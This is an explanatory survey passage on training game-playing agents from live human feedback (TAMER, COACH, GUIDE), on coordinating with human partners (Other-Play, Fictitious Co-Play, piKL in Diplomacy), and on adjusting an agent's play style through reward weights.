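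The original TAMER used a simple linear formula for its predictions and failed on Bowling, where the agent sees only the screen. Deep TAMER uses a neural network instead. Part of the network was trained beforehand to compress screen images, and the program stored every feedback signal and trained on it repeatedly. Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, giving around 1,000 signals. After seven minutes the agents' average score passed the trainers' own, and six of the nine agents ended up playing better than their trainers. Other deep reinforcement-learning methods had failed to learn Bowling well even after 50 million steps or more. Warnell and colleagues point out that the game suits this kind of training because it is hard to play well but easy to judge.

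### COACH: better or worse than usual?

If praise measures how good an action is, the same action should earn the same praise whatever the agent did before. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal quickly without crossing certain green squares. The workers rated each step on a slider from −50 (a scolding and a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The dog's behaviour was scripted. On the first two walks, one group saw it cross the green squares, another saw it take a safe detour, and a third saw it take the best route. On the third walk, every group saw it take the detour.

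Workers praised or blamed the dog for the same first step of that third walk depending on what it usually did. Those whose dog had been crossing the green squares gave an average of +9.8. Those who had already seen the detour twice gave −18.3, and those used to the best route gave −10.8. The researchers had told the workers in advance how good their dog was, which probably strengthened the effect.

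COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) therefore treats a press as an estimate of the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a now and then follows its policy. V(s) is the return it can expect if it follows its policy from the start. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose chasing raiders has an expected return of 0.13, waiting in the hall 0.25 and holding the doorway 0.35. If the guard nearly always chases, waiting in the hall has an advantage of +0.12 and deserves praise. Once the guard has learned to hold the doorway nearly always, waiting in the hall has an advantage of −0.10 and deserves blame. Holding the doorway then has an advantage close to zero, so a trainer who has stopped praising it may still approve of it.

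COACH changes the policy directly, without first learning to predict the feedback:

e ← λe + ∇ log π(s, a)

θ ← θ + α × f × e

In this rule, θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers and π(s, a) for the probability it gives to action a in state s. The term ∇ log π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more likely. The algorithm takes s and a from d decisions ago, to allow for the player's reaction time. The trace e is a fading record of recent actions, which is multiplied by λ at each step. The player's feedback is f, and praise makes the actions in the trace more likely while blame makes them less likely.

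For the guard in the fort, with a delay of one decision and λ = 0.5, the player's late praise gives "step out" a weight of 0, the wait after the strike 1, the strike 0.5 and the wait before it 0.25. COACH does not reward the step out of the doorway, but it credits the wait after the strike twice as much as the strike itself, because this player reacted more slowly than the one-decision delay allows for.

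The two methods also respond differently to repeated praise. MacGlashan and colleagues used many quick presses to train a robot with TAMER to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it with a single press, it drove forward. If the earlier presses had taught the robot to predict feedback of 4 for staying still, a single +1 would produce an error of −3 and lower the prediction. With COACH, any praise for staying still makes the robot more likely to do it again.

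COACH has been proven to converge only to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, and the proof assumes that the trainer's feedback follows the advantage or a similar quantity. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can behave sub-optimally whether people's feedback reflects reward, the desired policy or advantage. They proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges for all three, which is useful because a designer rarely knows which kind a new trainer will give.

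### How people used rewards in earlier systems

In the game Sophie's Kitchen, people used rewards to teach a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Of 18 participants, 17 succeeded, according to the website CogSci Summaries. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, found that people used rewards to guide the next action as well as to judge the last one. TAMER and COACH both apply feedback only to past actions. If a player presses "good" to mean "yes, now fetch the eggs", either method strengthens whatever the robot did just before. When Thomaz and Breazeal added a separate way to give guidance, Sophie's learning improved significantly on several measures.

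Thomaz (2006) also reports that people gave more praise than blame, perhaps because they felt the robot was ignoring the blame. This imbalance is a problem for any agent that adds feedback up as reward. MacGlashan and colleagues note that such agents often end up repeating loops of actions to keep collecting praise.

*Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes a program of the same name in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people met to chat. The program had nine possible actions, such as introducing two users, commenting on the mood of the room or starting a "roll call", a popular word game. Users could reward or punish it with explicit commands, and it also counted everyday commands such as "hug" and "spank" as weaker feedback. The researchers expected people to disagree, so Cobot learned each user's preferences separately and acted on a mixture of those of everyone in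 the room.

Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received feedback on about 5% of them, 3,171 times in all, from 254 users. Most of these users (218) gave feedback 20 times or fewer, but one gave it 594 times, nearly a fifth of the total. This user almost always preferred roll calls, and Cobot learned to choose them for this person with a probability of 0.99. The mix of Cobot's actions shifted strongly whenever this user came in.

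Cobot's average reward nevertheless fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues explain that users grew bored with actions they had once enjoyed, and that satisfied users stopped giving feedback. The advantage reading predicts this decline for a well-trained agent, so average reward is a poor measure of whether live training works.

In the game NERO, players use sliders instead of a praise button to set which behaviours count as good during training. *Real-Time Learning in the NERO Video Game* (Stanley, Cornelius and colleagues, 2021) describes how a player trains a team of virtual robots through customised exercises and then sends it to fight other players' teams. The robots learn by neuroevolution rather than reinforcement learning. *Real-Time Neuroevolution in the NERO Video Game* (Stanley, Bryant and Miikkulainen, 2005) introduced the method, which keeps a population of neural networks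 and replaces weak ones with altered copies of stronger ones as the game runs. Sliders avoid the fatigue and delays of giving praise by hand, but players can only use them to set preferences for qualities that the designers chose to measure.

### GUIDE: continuous feedback and a stand-in for the trainer

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) replaced button presses with mouse hovering. The trainer moves the pointer over a rating strip while watching the agent, and its position gives a value between −1 and 1 at every decision. Because the ratings are continuous, the system can correct for delay by shifting them all back by a fixed amount, two seconds in Bowling and one second in the other games. The researchers chose these delays by trying the system on themselves.

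GUIDE then does what TAMER avoids and adds the rating to the game's own reward:

r(t) = r_human(t) + r_game(t)

One test game, Find Treasure, shows why this helps. The agent searches a maze it can only partly see, losing 1 point at every step and gaining 10 when it reaches the treasure. Until it first finds the treasure, every step scores −1. If the trainer rates entering an unexplored corridor +0.6 and turning back −0.4, the totals become −0.4 and −1.4, and the agent can immediately tell which move is better. Researchers call such a step-by-step signal a dense reward. After two minutes of feedback, GUIDE agents explored the maze more efficiently than agents without a trainer.

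If the agent adds up its ratings, it could again learn loops that collect praise. Continuous rating makes this less likely, because a guard that stays in the doorway also earns praise at every step, as long as the trainer keeps the pointer high.

While the person rates, a second network learns to predict the ratings from what the agent sees and does. After ten minutes the person leaves, and this simulated trainer supplies the feedback for another ten minutes. Agents may exploit mistakes in this reward model, as they did with the frozen reward models in Atari. The agent also receives the game's own reward, which should limit the damage.

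Fifty adults with no knowledge of the algorithm trained agents in three games: a version of Bowling, Find Treasure, and a hide-and-seek game in which the agent chases a scripted opponent through a maze. Earlier studies of this kind mostly had fewer than ten trainers, often including the designers. In the two maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than the same reinforcement-learning algorithm's without a person, and it reached that algorithm's final success rate in half the training time. Averaged over all 50 trainers, GUIDE beat an improved Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. In Bowling, all the methods did about equally well.

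The comparison also included agents trained on a dense reward that experts wrote for the maze games, based on distance to the target and area explored. Zhang and colleagues treat these agents' performance as an upper limit for GUIDE. Ten minutes of live feedback from a person is more useful when nobody can write such a reward, and offers no clear benefit when someone can.

### Why trainers differ

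Before training their agents, GUIDE's participants took six short cognitive tests. The 15 with the highest scores trained better agents than the group as a whole. Tests of mentally rotating and fitting shapes were the best overall predictors of agent performance, and reaction time mattered in hide-and-seek.

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen used the same 50 people's ratings to build a better simulated trainer. GUIDE's network learns to predict each rating directly. If a trainer rates the same move +0.6 in the second minute and −0.4 in the eighth, the best single prediction is +0.1, which matches neither judgement. Ji and Chen instead compare ratings only within windows of ten, about five seconds of play, assuming that a person's standard barely changes in that time. Each window yields 45 pairs, and a pair counts as a tie if its ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale. The system then trains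 a reward model on these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula.

This method beat GUIDE in all three games when it used ratings from the 15 highest-scoring trainers. When it used all 50 trainers' ratings, it fell slightly below GUIDE in Find Treasure because some people's ratings were too noisy. Ji and Chen then had all 50 reward models vote on each pair and trained a new model on how strongly they agreed. Agents that continued training with this model did best overall and, in both maze games, beat those trained on the experts' dense reward. The experiments resumed from agents that GUIDE's participants had already partly trained, so no new trainers took part.

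Voting works here because everyone wants the same thing, to find the treasure or catch the opponent, so disagreements are mostly mistakes. In LambdaMOO, people often disagreed because their tastes differed, and a vote would have overridden the user who liked roll calls. It would also override a player who wants a guard to behave in an unusual way.

### Beyond small games

MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to train a real wheeled robot, a TurtleBot, which made a decision every 33 milliseconds from camera images. It learned five behaviours, including following a ball and backing away from it, each in under two minutes. One button gave ordinary praise, which had about a fifth of its effect on actions one second earlier. Another gave stronger praise, which had 83% of its effect on actions a minute earlier, so one press could reward a whole sequence. To teach the robot to approach a cylinder,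 the trainer first taught it to follow the ball, led it to the cylinder with the ball and then pressed the stronger button. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned only the simpler behaviours.

The robot had considerable help, though. Its trainer was one of the researchers, and the team had designed image features by hand to pick out the colours of the ball and the cylinder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) introduced Deep COACH, which learns from raw screen images in Minecraft instead of hand-designed features.

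Pixels2Play and DeepMind's Playhouse agent were trained before players used them. One reason to train in advance is the amount of data needed. The Playhouse raters gave five million marks, which would have taken roughly 5,000 live sessions of 15 minutes at the rate of Warnell's Bowling trainers. Training in advance also lets developers pool many people's judgements and test the finished agent. An agent that keeps learning from its player can change after testing, and such changes are hard to predict, as with the robot that drove off after praise.

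Live training also competes with playing for the player's attention. The trainers of the Tetris, Bowling and maze agents only had to watch. In LambdaMOO, where people had come to talk, 95% of Cobot's actions got no response. A player who is down in the cellar can't rate the guard. NERO made training a separate part of the game, before the fighting. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) note that agents that seek long-term reward are easier on the trainer when they work, but are harder to design, and at the time TAMER still did better on many complex tasks.

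## Why do agents that play well with copies of themselves fail with people?

Training an agent live takes the player's attention away from the game, so it would help if the agent could already cooperate well with a partner it hasn't trained with, which researchers call zero-shot coordination. Self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself, has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker, but agents that coordinate almost perfectly with their own copies often do badly with people.

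Part of the explanation is that an agent that has met only perfect play gains from an opponent's mistakes but suffers from a partner's. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two tiny games. In the competitive game, the agent plans for a perfect opponent and picks a branch that should earn it 3. If the human errs, it earns 7. In the cooperative game, the agent picks a branch that earns the team 8 if the human makes the best reply. If the human does anything else, the team gets 1, the worst result in the game.

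### The lever game

Even two perfect players can fail together if there are several equally good ways to cooperate. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a game of ten levers, nine worth 1 point and one worth 0.9. Two players who can't communicate each pull a lever. If they pull the same one, the team gets its points, and otherwise the team gets nothing.

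In self-play, the agent begins by pulling levers at random. Eventually the two copies match by chance, perhaps on the fourth lever, and training makes both more likely to pull that lever again. The agent ends up always pulling the fourth lever and earning 1. A second agent, trained separately from a different random start, may settle on the seventh. When two such agents meet, they match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average.

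Two strangers who both chose the 0.9 lever would have earned 0.9 every time. It is the only lever they can both single out, because nothing in the game distinguishes the other nine from each other. Self-play never settles on it, because it pays less than the others when the partner is a copy. More training doesn't help, because the agent already gets the highest possible score with its copy.

A rule such as "always the fourth lever" is an arbitrary convention. It works only if both players follow it, and another rule would have worked just as well. The guard and the key-fetcher in the fort need a convention to pass each other on the cellar stairs. Two copies that have learned to keep left pass smoothly, but either copy will bump into a person who keeps right.

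### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues studied this problem in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking video game. Two chefs put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it, which earns the team 20 points. The researchers built five small kitchens, including one where the chefs easily block each other and a ring where both must walk in the same direction. In another, called Forced Coordination, a wall separates the chefs and neither can serve a soup alone.

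The researchers recorded 12 to 17 games per kitchen between pairs of people and split the recordings in half. They used behavioural cloning to build a human model from each half, one for training agents and the other for testing them. The agent then learned by reinforcement learning, with the first model as the other chef. In most kitchens, it had to start in self-play and gradually switch to playing with the model, because agents that trained with the model from the beginning tended to let it do all the work.

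Self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves. They scored far lower with the second human model, and struggled to match an agent that imitated people. Agents trained with a human model did much better.

The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each person with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model outscored the self-play agents in three kitchens and roughly equalled the best of them in the other two. Overall, its lead over ordinary self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01) but smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around the self-play agent's habits. The evidence is also somewhat fragile, because the researchers removed the games of participants who mostly watched the agent or got in its way before running the analysis. With those games included, the lead fell just short of significance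 (p = 0.06).

In the ring kitchen, self-play agents usually stuck to one direction and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one and waited there for soup while the person filled the other. The agent trained with the human model used both pots and often followed the person's choice of route.

### Making conventions useless: Other-Play

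One family of remedies varies what the agent meets in training, so that a private convention stops paying. Hu and colleagues do this with Other-Play, which changes self-play as follows:

1. The designer lists the game's symmetries, meaning the ways to relabel it that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, these are all the ways to shuffle the nine equal levers.
2. At the start of each training game, the program draws a random relabelling for each player. One player's fourth lever may be the other's seventh.
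3. Both copies play as usual, and training raises their shared reward.

The agent thus maximises its average return over all relabellings φ:

average over φ of J(π, φ(π))

Here J is a pair's expected return, π is the agent's policy, and φ(π) is the same policy with its labels shuffled. Always pulling the fourth lever now earns 0.11 even in training, while pulling the odd lever earns 0.9, so ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to pull the odd one.

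The larger test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They use a limited supply of hints about colour or number to play cards of five colours in rising order, for up to 25 points. Three wrong plays end the game. Self-play agents give hints secret meanings. In one pair of separately trained agents, one named a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but the other took that hint to mean "play your second card". Other-Play shuffles the colours, so a signal that depends on a particular colour fails.

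Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, then paired each agent with itself and with the other 11. Two of the methods also trained agents to predict whether their own cards were playable, which encourages them to use the literal content of hints.

| Training method | Average score with itself | Average score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
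| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-Play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores in the middle column are almost identical, so a designer who tests agents only with their copies can't see the problem.

The researchers also tested two agents with 20 members of a board-game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. The players averaged 15.75 points with the best Other-Play agent and lost all three lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% with a leading self-play agent. Two different people played each shuffled deck, one with each agent, and Other-Play scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and lower on three. The self-play agent averaged 20.99 with versions of itself trained from other random starts, so coordinating with separately trained agents doesn't guarantee coordination with people. A later Hanabi study found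 that a good score doesn't guarantee that people like the partner, either.

Other-Play works only for symmetries the designer knows about, and its shuffling doesn't remove every private convention. One Other-Play agent learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that still works when the colours are shuffled.

### Training with many partners

Fictitious Co-Play needs neither a list of symmetries nor recordings of people. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, describe two stages:

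1. Train 32 agents separately in self-play, each from a different random start. Keep three snapshots of each: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained.
2. Freeze these 96 partners. Train a new agent with a partner drawn at random for every game.

The 32 agents settle on different conventions, so the new agent has to find out which way round its partner is walking. The partners are frozen, so the new agent has to do all the adapting. The early snapshots stand in for beginners. When paired with a human model, agents that had trained with all three snapshots delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 for agents that had trained only with fully trained partners. With untrained partners, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0.

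Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute rounds each with various agents. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a group trained together, or an agent trained with a human model. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to all three, though its lead over the agent trained with a human model was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047). But this was a modest test of human data, because the human model had learned from half of five recorded games per kitchen, fewer than Carroll and colleagues used.

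All 96 partners were trained on the same reward, which the designer wrote. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a possible failure in a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. A person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup. The Fictitious Co-Play agent adds onions anyway, which makes the soup worthless. The paper recommends adding partners with varied preferences to the pool, including preferences that lower the score.

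Random starts may also fail to produce enough different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) presents CoMeDi, which trains partners on deliberately varied conventions. In a test with 25 people in the ring kitchen, participants averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner. Of the four agents tested, they scored higher than that only with CoMeDi.

### Training in many kitchens

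An agent can also learn to cooperate with strangers while playing only with a copy of itself, if the surroundings keep changing. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) first shows this in a small grid game. Two players start on opposite sides of the grid, equally far from two green squares. Each step deducts 1 point, and the team earns 3 points for every step on which the players stand on different green squares.

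In a fixed grid, an agent trained by self-play settles on a rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down", and half of all separately trained agents could learn the opposite rule. Fictitious Co-Play teaches an agent to take whichever square its partner leaves free, but the agent fails when the squares move. Jha and colleagues moved the players and the squares at random before every game. "Red goes up" is then useless because there may be nothing above red, so a rule that works everywhere has to refer to the squares and the partner.

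The test paired the resulting agents with separately trained partners in the original grid, which was left out of training. A perfect player takes three steps to reach a square, gains 2 points a step for the remaining 97, and finishes with 191 points. That is 0.955 of the 200 points available to a player who starts on a square. The agents scored 0.931 on the same scale.

For Overcooked, the researchers wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens, and again left out the five standard ones. Agents trained on a single kitchen, including Fictitious Co-Play agents, scored zero in 100 new kitchens. Agents trained across kitchens coped with new kitchens and new partners.

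Eighty people then played with the agents, 40 in each of two standard kitchens. The cross-environment agent had never seen either kitchen, while its main rivals had trained in the one where they were tested. It still outscored Fictitious Co-Play, but it scored lower than E3T, a form of self-play in which the partner sometimes acts at random and the agent learns to predict the partner's moves. People nevertheless rated the cross-environment agent more highly than E3T as a partner. They found it more adaptable and less frustrating, and they collided with it less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that the agent's adaptability may lower its score, because it follows people into poor strategies.

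### Staying close to human play

Varied training can't teach an agent a convention that exists only among people. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) give language as the clearest example in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Two copies that learn to talk from scratch could develop a code that works well, but it would almost certainly not be English. The second group of remedies therefore starts from recorded human play and lets the agent depart from it only for a good reason.

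Copying people outright isn't enough, because cloned agents are often weaker than the people they copy. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, give the example of a chess program trained on games by players rated 1900 to 1999, which plays below that level in all but the fastest games. Their method, piKL, chooses a policy π that maximises

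average value of the actions − λ × KL(π, τ)

Here τ is the cloned human policy. KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and it grows quickly when the agent favours actions that people almost never take. The number λ sets the price of departing from human play. Once the value of each action is known, the best policy has a simple form:

π(a) is proportional to τ(a) × exp(value(a) / λ)

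The probability that the agent takes an action is the probability that a human would take it, multiplied by a factor that grows with the action's value. Suppose the player runs up the cellar stairs with the key while the guard stands at the top. In recordings, most human guards step left, some freeze and block the stairs, and a few vault over the railing. Vaulting has the highest value because the agent's copies have learned to expect it.

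| Action | Value | Human probability | piKL with λ = 0.1 | piKL with λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step left | 0.30 | 60% | 90% | 17% |
| Freeze | 0.05 | 38% | 5% | 0% |
| Vault the railing | 0.35 | 2% | 5% | 83% |

When λ is 0.1, the guard avoids the common human mistake but still follows the common human habit. When λ is 0.01, a small gain in value outweighs the habit, so the guard does what would work with copies of itself. When λ is very large, the guard chooses each action with the same probability as people do.

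With the right setting, this rule can make an agent both stronger and more humanlike. Jacob and colleagues applied a closely related search method to the chess program, and its accuracy at predicting the moves of players rated about 1900 rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. Across chess and Go, some settings predicted human moves better than the cloned policy and beat it in more than 90% of games. The tests used recorded moves and games against programs, and none involved playing with people.

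### Diplomacy with people

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players who compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Everyone moves at once, and a unit can support another player's attack or defence, so players can hardly win without temporary allies. In the no-press version, players can't talk, so they have to show their intentions through their moves.

DORA, an agent trained by self-play without human data, is superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where there is nobody to cooperate with. In the full game, it plays poorly with anyone but copies of itself. Starting self-play from a policy trained to imitate people helps a little, but Bakhtin and colleagues found that the agent still drifts away from human play as it trains.

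The agent Diplodocus keeps the human policy as a fixed reference throughout self-play. On every turn, it predicts the other players' moves with the piKL rule and works out its own best response. Because people differ in skill, it assumes a range of λ values for them, where a higher λ means that a player relies more on habit and calculates less. Diplodocus itself plays with a low λ, except on the opening turn, when it stays closer to human habits.

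The researchers tested four agents in 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that one player was a program but not which. A player's score depends on its share of the supply centres, and the average score is one seventh, or about 14%.

| Agent | Training | Average score in 50 games |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play held closer to human play | 27% ± 4% |
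| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play held less close to human play | 26% ± 4% |
| BRBot | Best response to a cloned human policy | 23% ± 4% |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% ± 3% |

Both versions of Diplodocus scored higher on average than every person who played more than two games. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with. The margins of error are wide, and Bakhtin and colleagues note that the tournament doesn't clearly show whether Diplodocus is better than BRBot, which trained much like the human-model agent in Overcooked. The gap between these three agents and DORA is much larger.

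*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes Cicero, an agent from Meta that plays the full game, including the negotiations. It infers other players' intentions from their messages and the state of the game, plans its moves with a form of piKL, and writes messages that fit the plan. In 40 games against people in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Its language model also contributed to this result, so we can't tell from it how much piKL helped. Also, Diplomacy scores measure how well the agent did for itself, whereas partners in Hanabi and Overcooked share one score.

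*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies the same idea to Hanabi. The researchers first use piKL with a range of λ values to model players of different skill, then train an agent to partner with these models while keeping its play close to a policy cloned from human games. Other researchers have since used piKL to model human players in Minecraft.

### How much coordination do these games require?

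Much of this evidence comes from Overcooked, and critics object that its kitchens reward little real coordination. Only one of the five standard layouts, Forced Coordination, requires two chefs to serve a soup. Carroll and colleagues discarded recordings of pairs who scored less than one person could alone, which in one kitchen was 280 points, or 14 soups. A fast agent can therefore raise the team's score by ignoring its partner. Jha and colleagues add that separately trained agents may score well together only because they happened to learn the same habit, such as walking clockwise. To check for this, they also paired agents trained by different methods.

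Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues (2025) make a more fundamental criticism in *OvercookedV2*. They conclude that self-play agents fail in the original kitchens mainly because a stranger leads them into situations they have never seen, and much less because their conventions clash. When the researchers added situations that an unfamiliar partner might bring about to self-play training, separately trained agents coordinated well in those kitchens. Carroll and colleagues had considered a similar explanation in 2019 and thought it unlikely. If the 2025 conclusion is right, Fictitious Co-Play and cross-environment training may owe much of their success with people to the wider range of situations they cover. In the lever game and Hanabi, however, two players can follow incompatible rules even in a familiar situation.

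OvercookedV2 is also a new version of the game, in which one player may know something the other doesn't, such as which soup to cook, and some events are random. In this version, practising in more situations was no longer enough. The tests paired agents only with other agents.

For Hanabi, Dizdarevic and colleagues (2025) set up the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* to make tests cheaper and easier to repeat. They trained models of human players on a large collection of human games and host them online as test partners. Developers get only 3,079 recorded games for training, which favours methods that need little human data. Because the test partners are models, a high score doesn't show how well an agent would play with people.

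The most recent proposal builds human limits into the training partners. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) use a game in which two players land one spacecraft, one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. Neither can land it alone, which answers the objection to Overcooked. They trained 45 partners that see the craft's state about a tenth of a second late, need more time to press a key, pause before their next action, and miss small changes in speed and tilt. The lengths of the delays and the size of the changes missed vary from partner to partner. An agent then learned to work the main engine while these partners steered.

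To check how closely the partners' play resembled people's, 20 people played the game alone. They pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second, compared with 1.62 for the limited partners and 6.12 for agents without such limits. Across 22 measures of play, the limited partners were at a distance of 4.12 from people, and the agents without limits were at 7.41. The limited partners still differed from people, since two random halves of the human group were only 1.19 apart.

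No one has yet played with the trained agents. The new agent and a Fictitious Co-Play agent did about equally well with artificial partners that neither had trained with. Only the new agent scored higher with other kinds of partner than with its own kind. But its own kind, the limited partners, were the hardest for every agent to work with, so part of that rise came from easier partners. Simmons and colleagues plan a study in which 100 people will play with each type of agent, partly to find out whether rankings from artificial partners hold with people.

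## How can a player change an agent's style of play during a game?

An agent that cooperates well with strangers may still play in a way that a particular player dislikes or only sometimes likes. The player can use style weights to change how the agent plays during a game.

### One policy, many styles

The agent's total reward, r, is the task reward plus each style's reward, r₁ to rₙ, multiplied by its weight, w₁ to wₙ:

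r = r_task + w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

The policy receives the reward weights along with the observation. These weights vary between training episodes, so the policy learns which behavior earns the most reward under each setting.

Suppose the guard can hold the door in two ways. In plan A, it fights every raider, which always works but is noisy. In plan B, it silently braces the door, but raiders sometimes break through. Over a round, plan A scores 1.0 for the task and 0.1 for quietness, while plan B scores 0.7 and 0.9. With a weight of w on quietness, the totals are 1.0 + 0.1w for plan A and 0.7 + 0.9w for plan B. They are equal when 0.3 = 0.8w, so the agent switches to plan B when the weight rises above 0.375.

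| Weight on quietness | Plan A | Plan B | The guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.95 | 0.25 | fights |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | fights |
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.97 | fights |
| 0.4 | 1.04 | 1.06 | braces the door |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.60 | braces the door |

The guard keeps the same plan as the weight rises from 0 to 0.3, then switches to a completely different one by 0.4. Intermediate plans would make the control smoother. For example, if the guard could also brace the door and fight only those who break through, earning 0.9 and 0.5, it would choose that plan at weights between 0.25 and 0.5.

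### From separate agents to one adjustable agent

Researchers still use the older approach of training a separate agent for each style. In *Stack more levels* (2026), three Mario agents share a basic reward for getting through the level. The "killer" also gets a bonus for engaging enemies, and the "collector" gets one for gathering coins and power-ups, while the "runner" heads for the end. A user can choose among the three but can't ask for a style in between.

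*Configurable Agent With Reward As Input* (Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble, 2022) describes a single agent, CARI, trained to play a turn-based shooter in which three heroes fight five enemies for up to ten turns. Seven reward weights covered the distance between the heroes and events such as winning, stabbing and taking damage. Before each training game, the program drew every weight at random from a set range. Training CARI took 15 hours, compared with 105 hours for seven separate agents.

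Shared training also reduced a problem with one of the separate agents. This agent was rewarded at the end of every turn for keeping its heroes close together, so it earned more reward from a long game than from a quick win. It won only 44% of its 500 test games and drew 38%. CARI, given the same weights, won 72% and drew 14%. The researchers think CARI did better because it had learned about both rewards from games in which their weights differed. But CARI's heroes also stood further apart, averaging 4.8 squares instead of 3.0, so some of the extra wins may have come from following the style less closely. With the weights for a sniper or a knife fighter, CARI won less often than the separate agents.

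In another 20,000 games with random weights, CARI's behaviour changed with the settings, including some slightly outside the training range. CARI was meant for game designers who want to test an unfinished game against many kinds of player.

### Training Sony's coachable agents

Capobianco and colleagues applied the same idea to fast commercial games. In Horizon Forbidden West, their agent controls the heroine, Aloy, who fights animal-like machines with a spear, traps and six projectile weapons. The agent takes the player's place and has no human partner. It reads data such as positions and health from the game engine and chooses controller inputs five times a second.

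The researchers chose the styles and wrote rewards for 18 of them: one for fighting with the spear, one for traps, six for individual weapons, seven for elements such as fire and frost, and three for removing parts of a machine. Two more styles need no new reward. With all weights at zero, the agent plays in its default style, which relies heavily on an explosive weapon called the Skykiller. The agent mostly avoids the Skykiller when that weapon's weight is negative.

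Many of these styles conflict, since Aloy can't do most of her damage with the spear and most of it with a bow. Before each training fight, the program therefore chose the weights in one of three ways:

- In 87% of fights, it picked one style, drew its weight at random from a set range and left the others at zero.
- In 10%, it drew all 18 weights independently.
- In 3%, it set all of them to zero.

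The weights then stayed the same until the fight ended. The system stored the agent's experience and reused it under other weights, a technique called task impersonation. For example, the guard might strike a raider and earn 0.1 for the task, −0.5 for quietness and 0.5 for aggression. With a weight of 1 on quietness and 0 on aggression, the reward is −0.4. With weights of 0 and 0.6, it is 0.4. The weights affect the reward but not what happens in the game, so the agent can also learn about aggressive play from a recording of quiet play. Each time the Sony program trained on a stored step, it used the original weights and four newly drawn sets, so one step served as five examples.

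To find out which parts of this method mattered, the researchers changed one part at a time, trained each version five times, and tested it against two of the hardest machines. Without relabelling, the agent won much less often and followed the requested style much less closely. Relabelling with one extra set of weights was better than none, but the agent won less often than with four. Drawing all the weights independently in every fight also gave much worse results, though the tests requested only one style at a time, which favours training on one style at a time.

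More surprisingly, performance also dropped when the active style always had the same weight in training, even though the tests used that weight. Practicing with weaker and stronger versions of a style apparently helped the agent learn the version it was tested on. Storing experience separately by style made almost no difference.

### How style affects winning

The main test covered 20 styles, 19 machines and three locations. Each of five separately trained policies fought ten battles in every combination, for a total of 57,000. For most styles, the style score was the share of damage the agent dealt in the requested way, but for part removal it was the share of the relevant parts the agent removed.

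| Requested style | Style score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Default | not applicable | 1.00 |
| Spear (melee) | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Traps | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Six weapons | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.88 to 0.99 |
| Seven elements | 0.41 to 0.85 | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Three kinds of part removal | 0.37 to 0.60 | 0.94 to 0.97 |

The agent followed weapon requests almost perfectly. Element requests are harder to follow because damage counts only while the machine is in the right state, such as burning, which the agent has to cause first.

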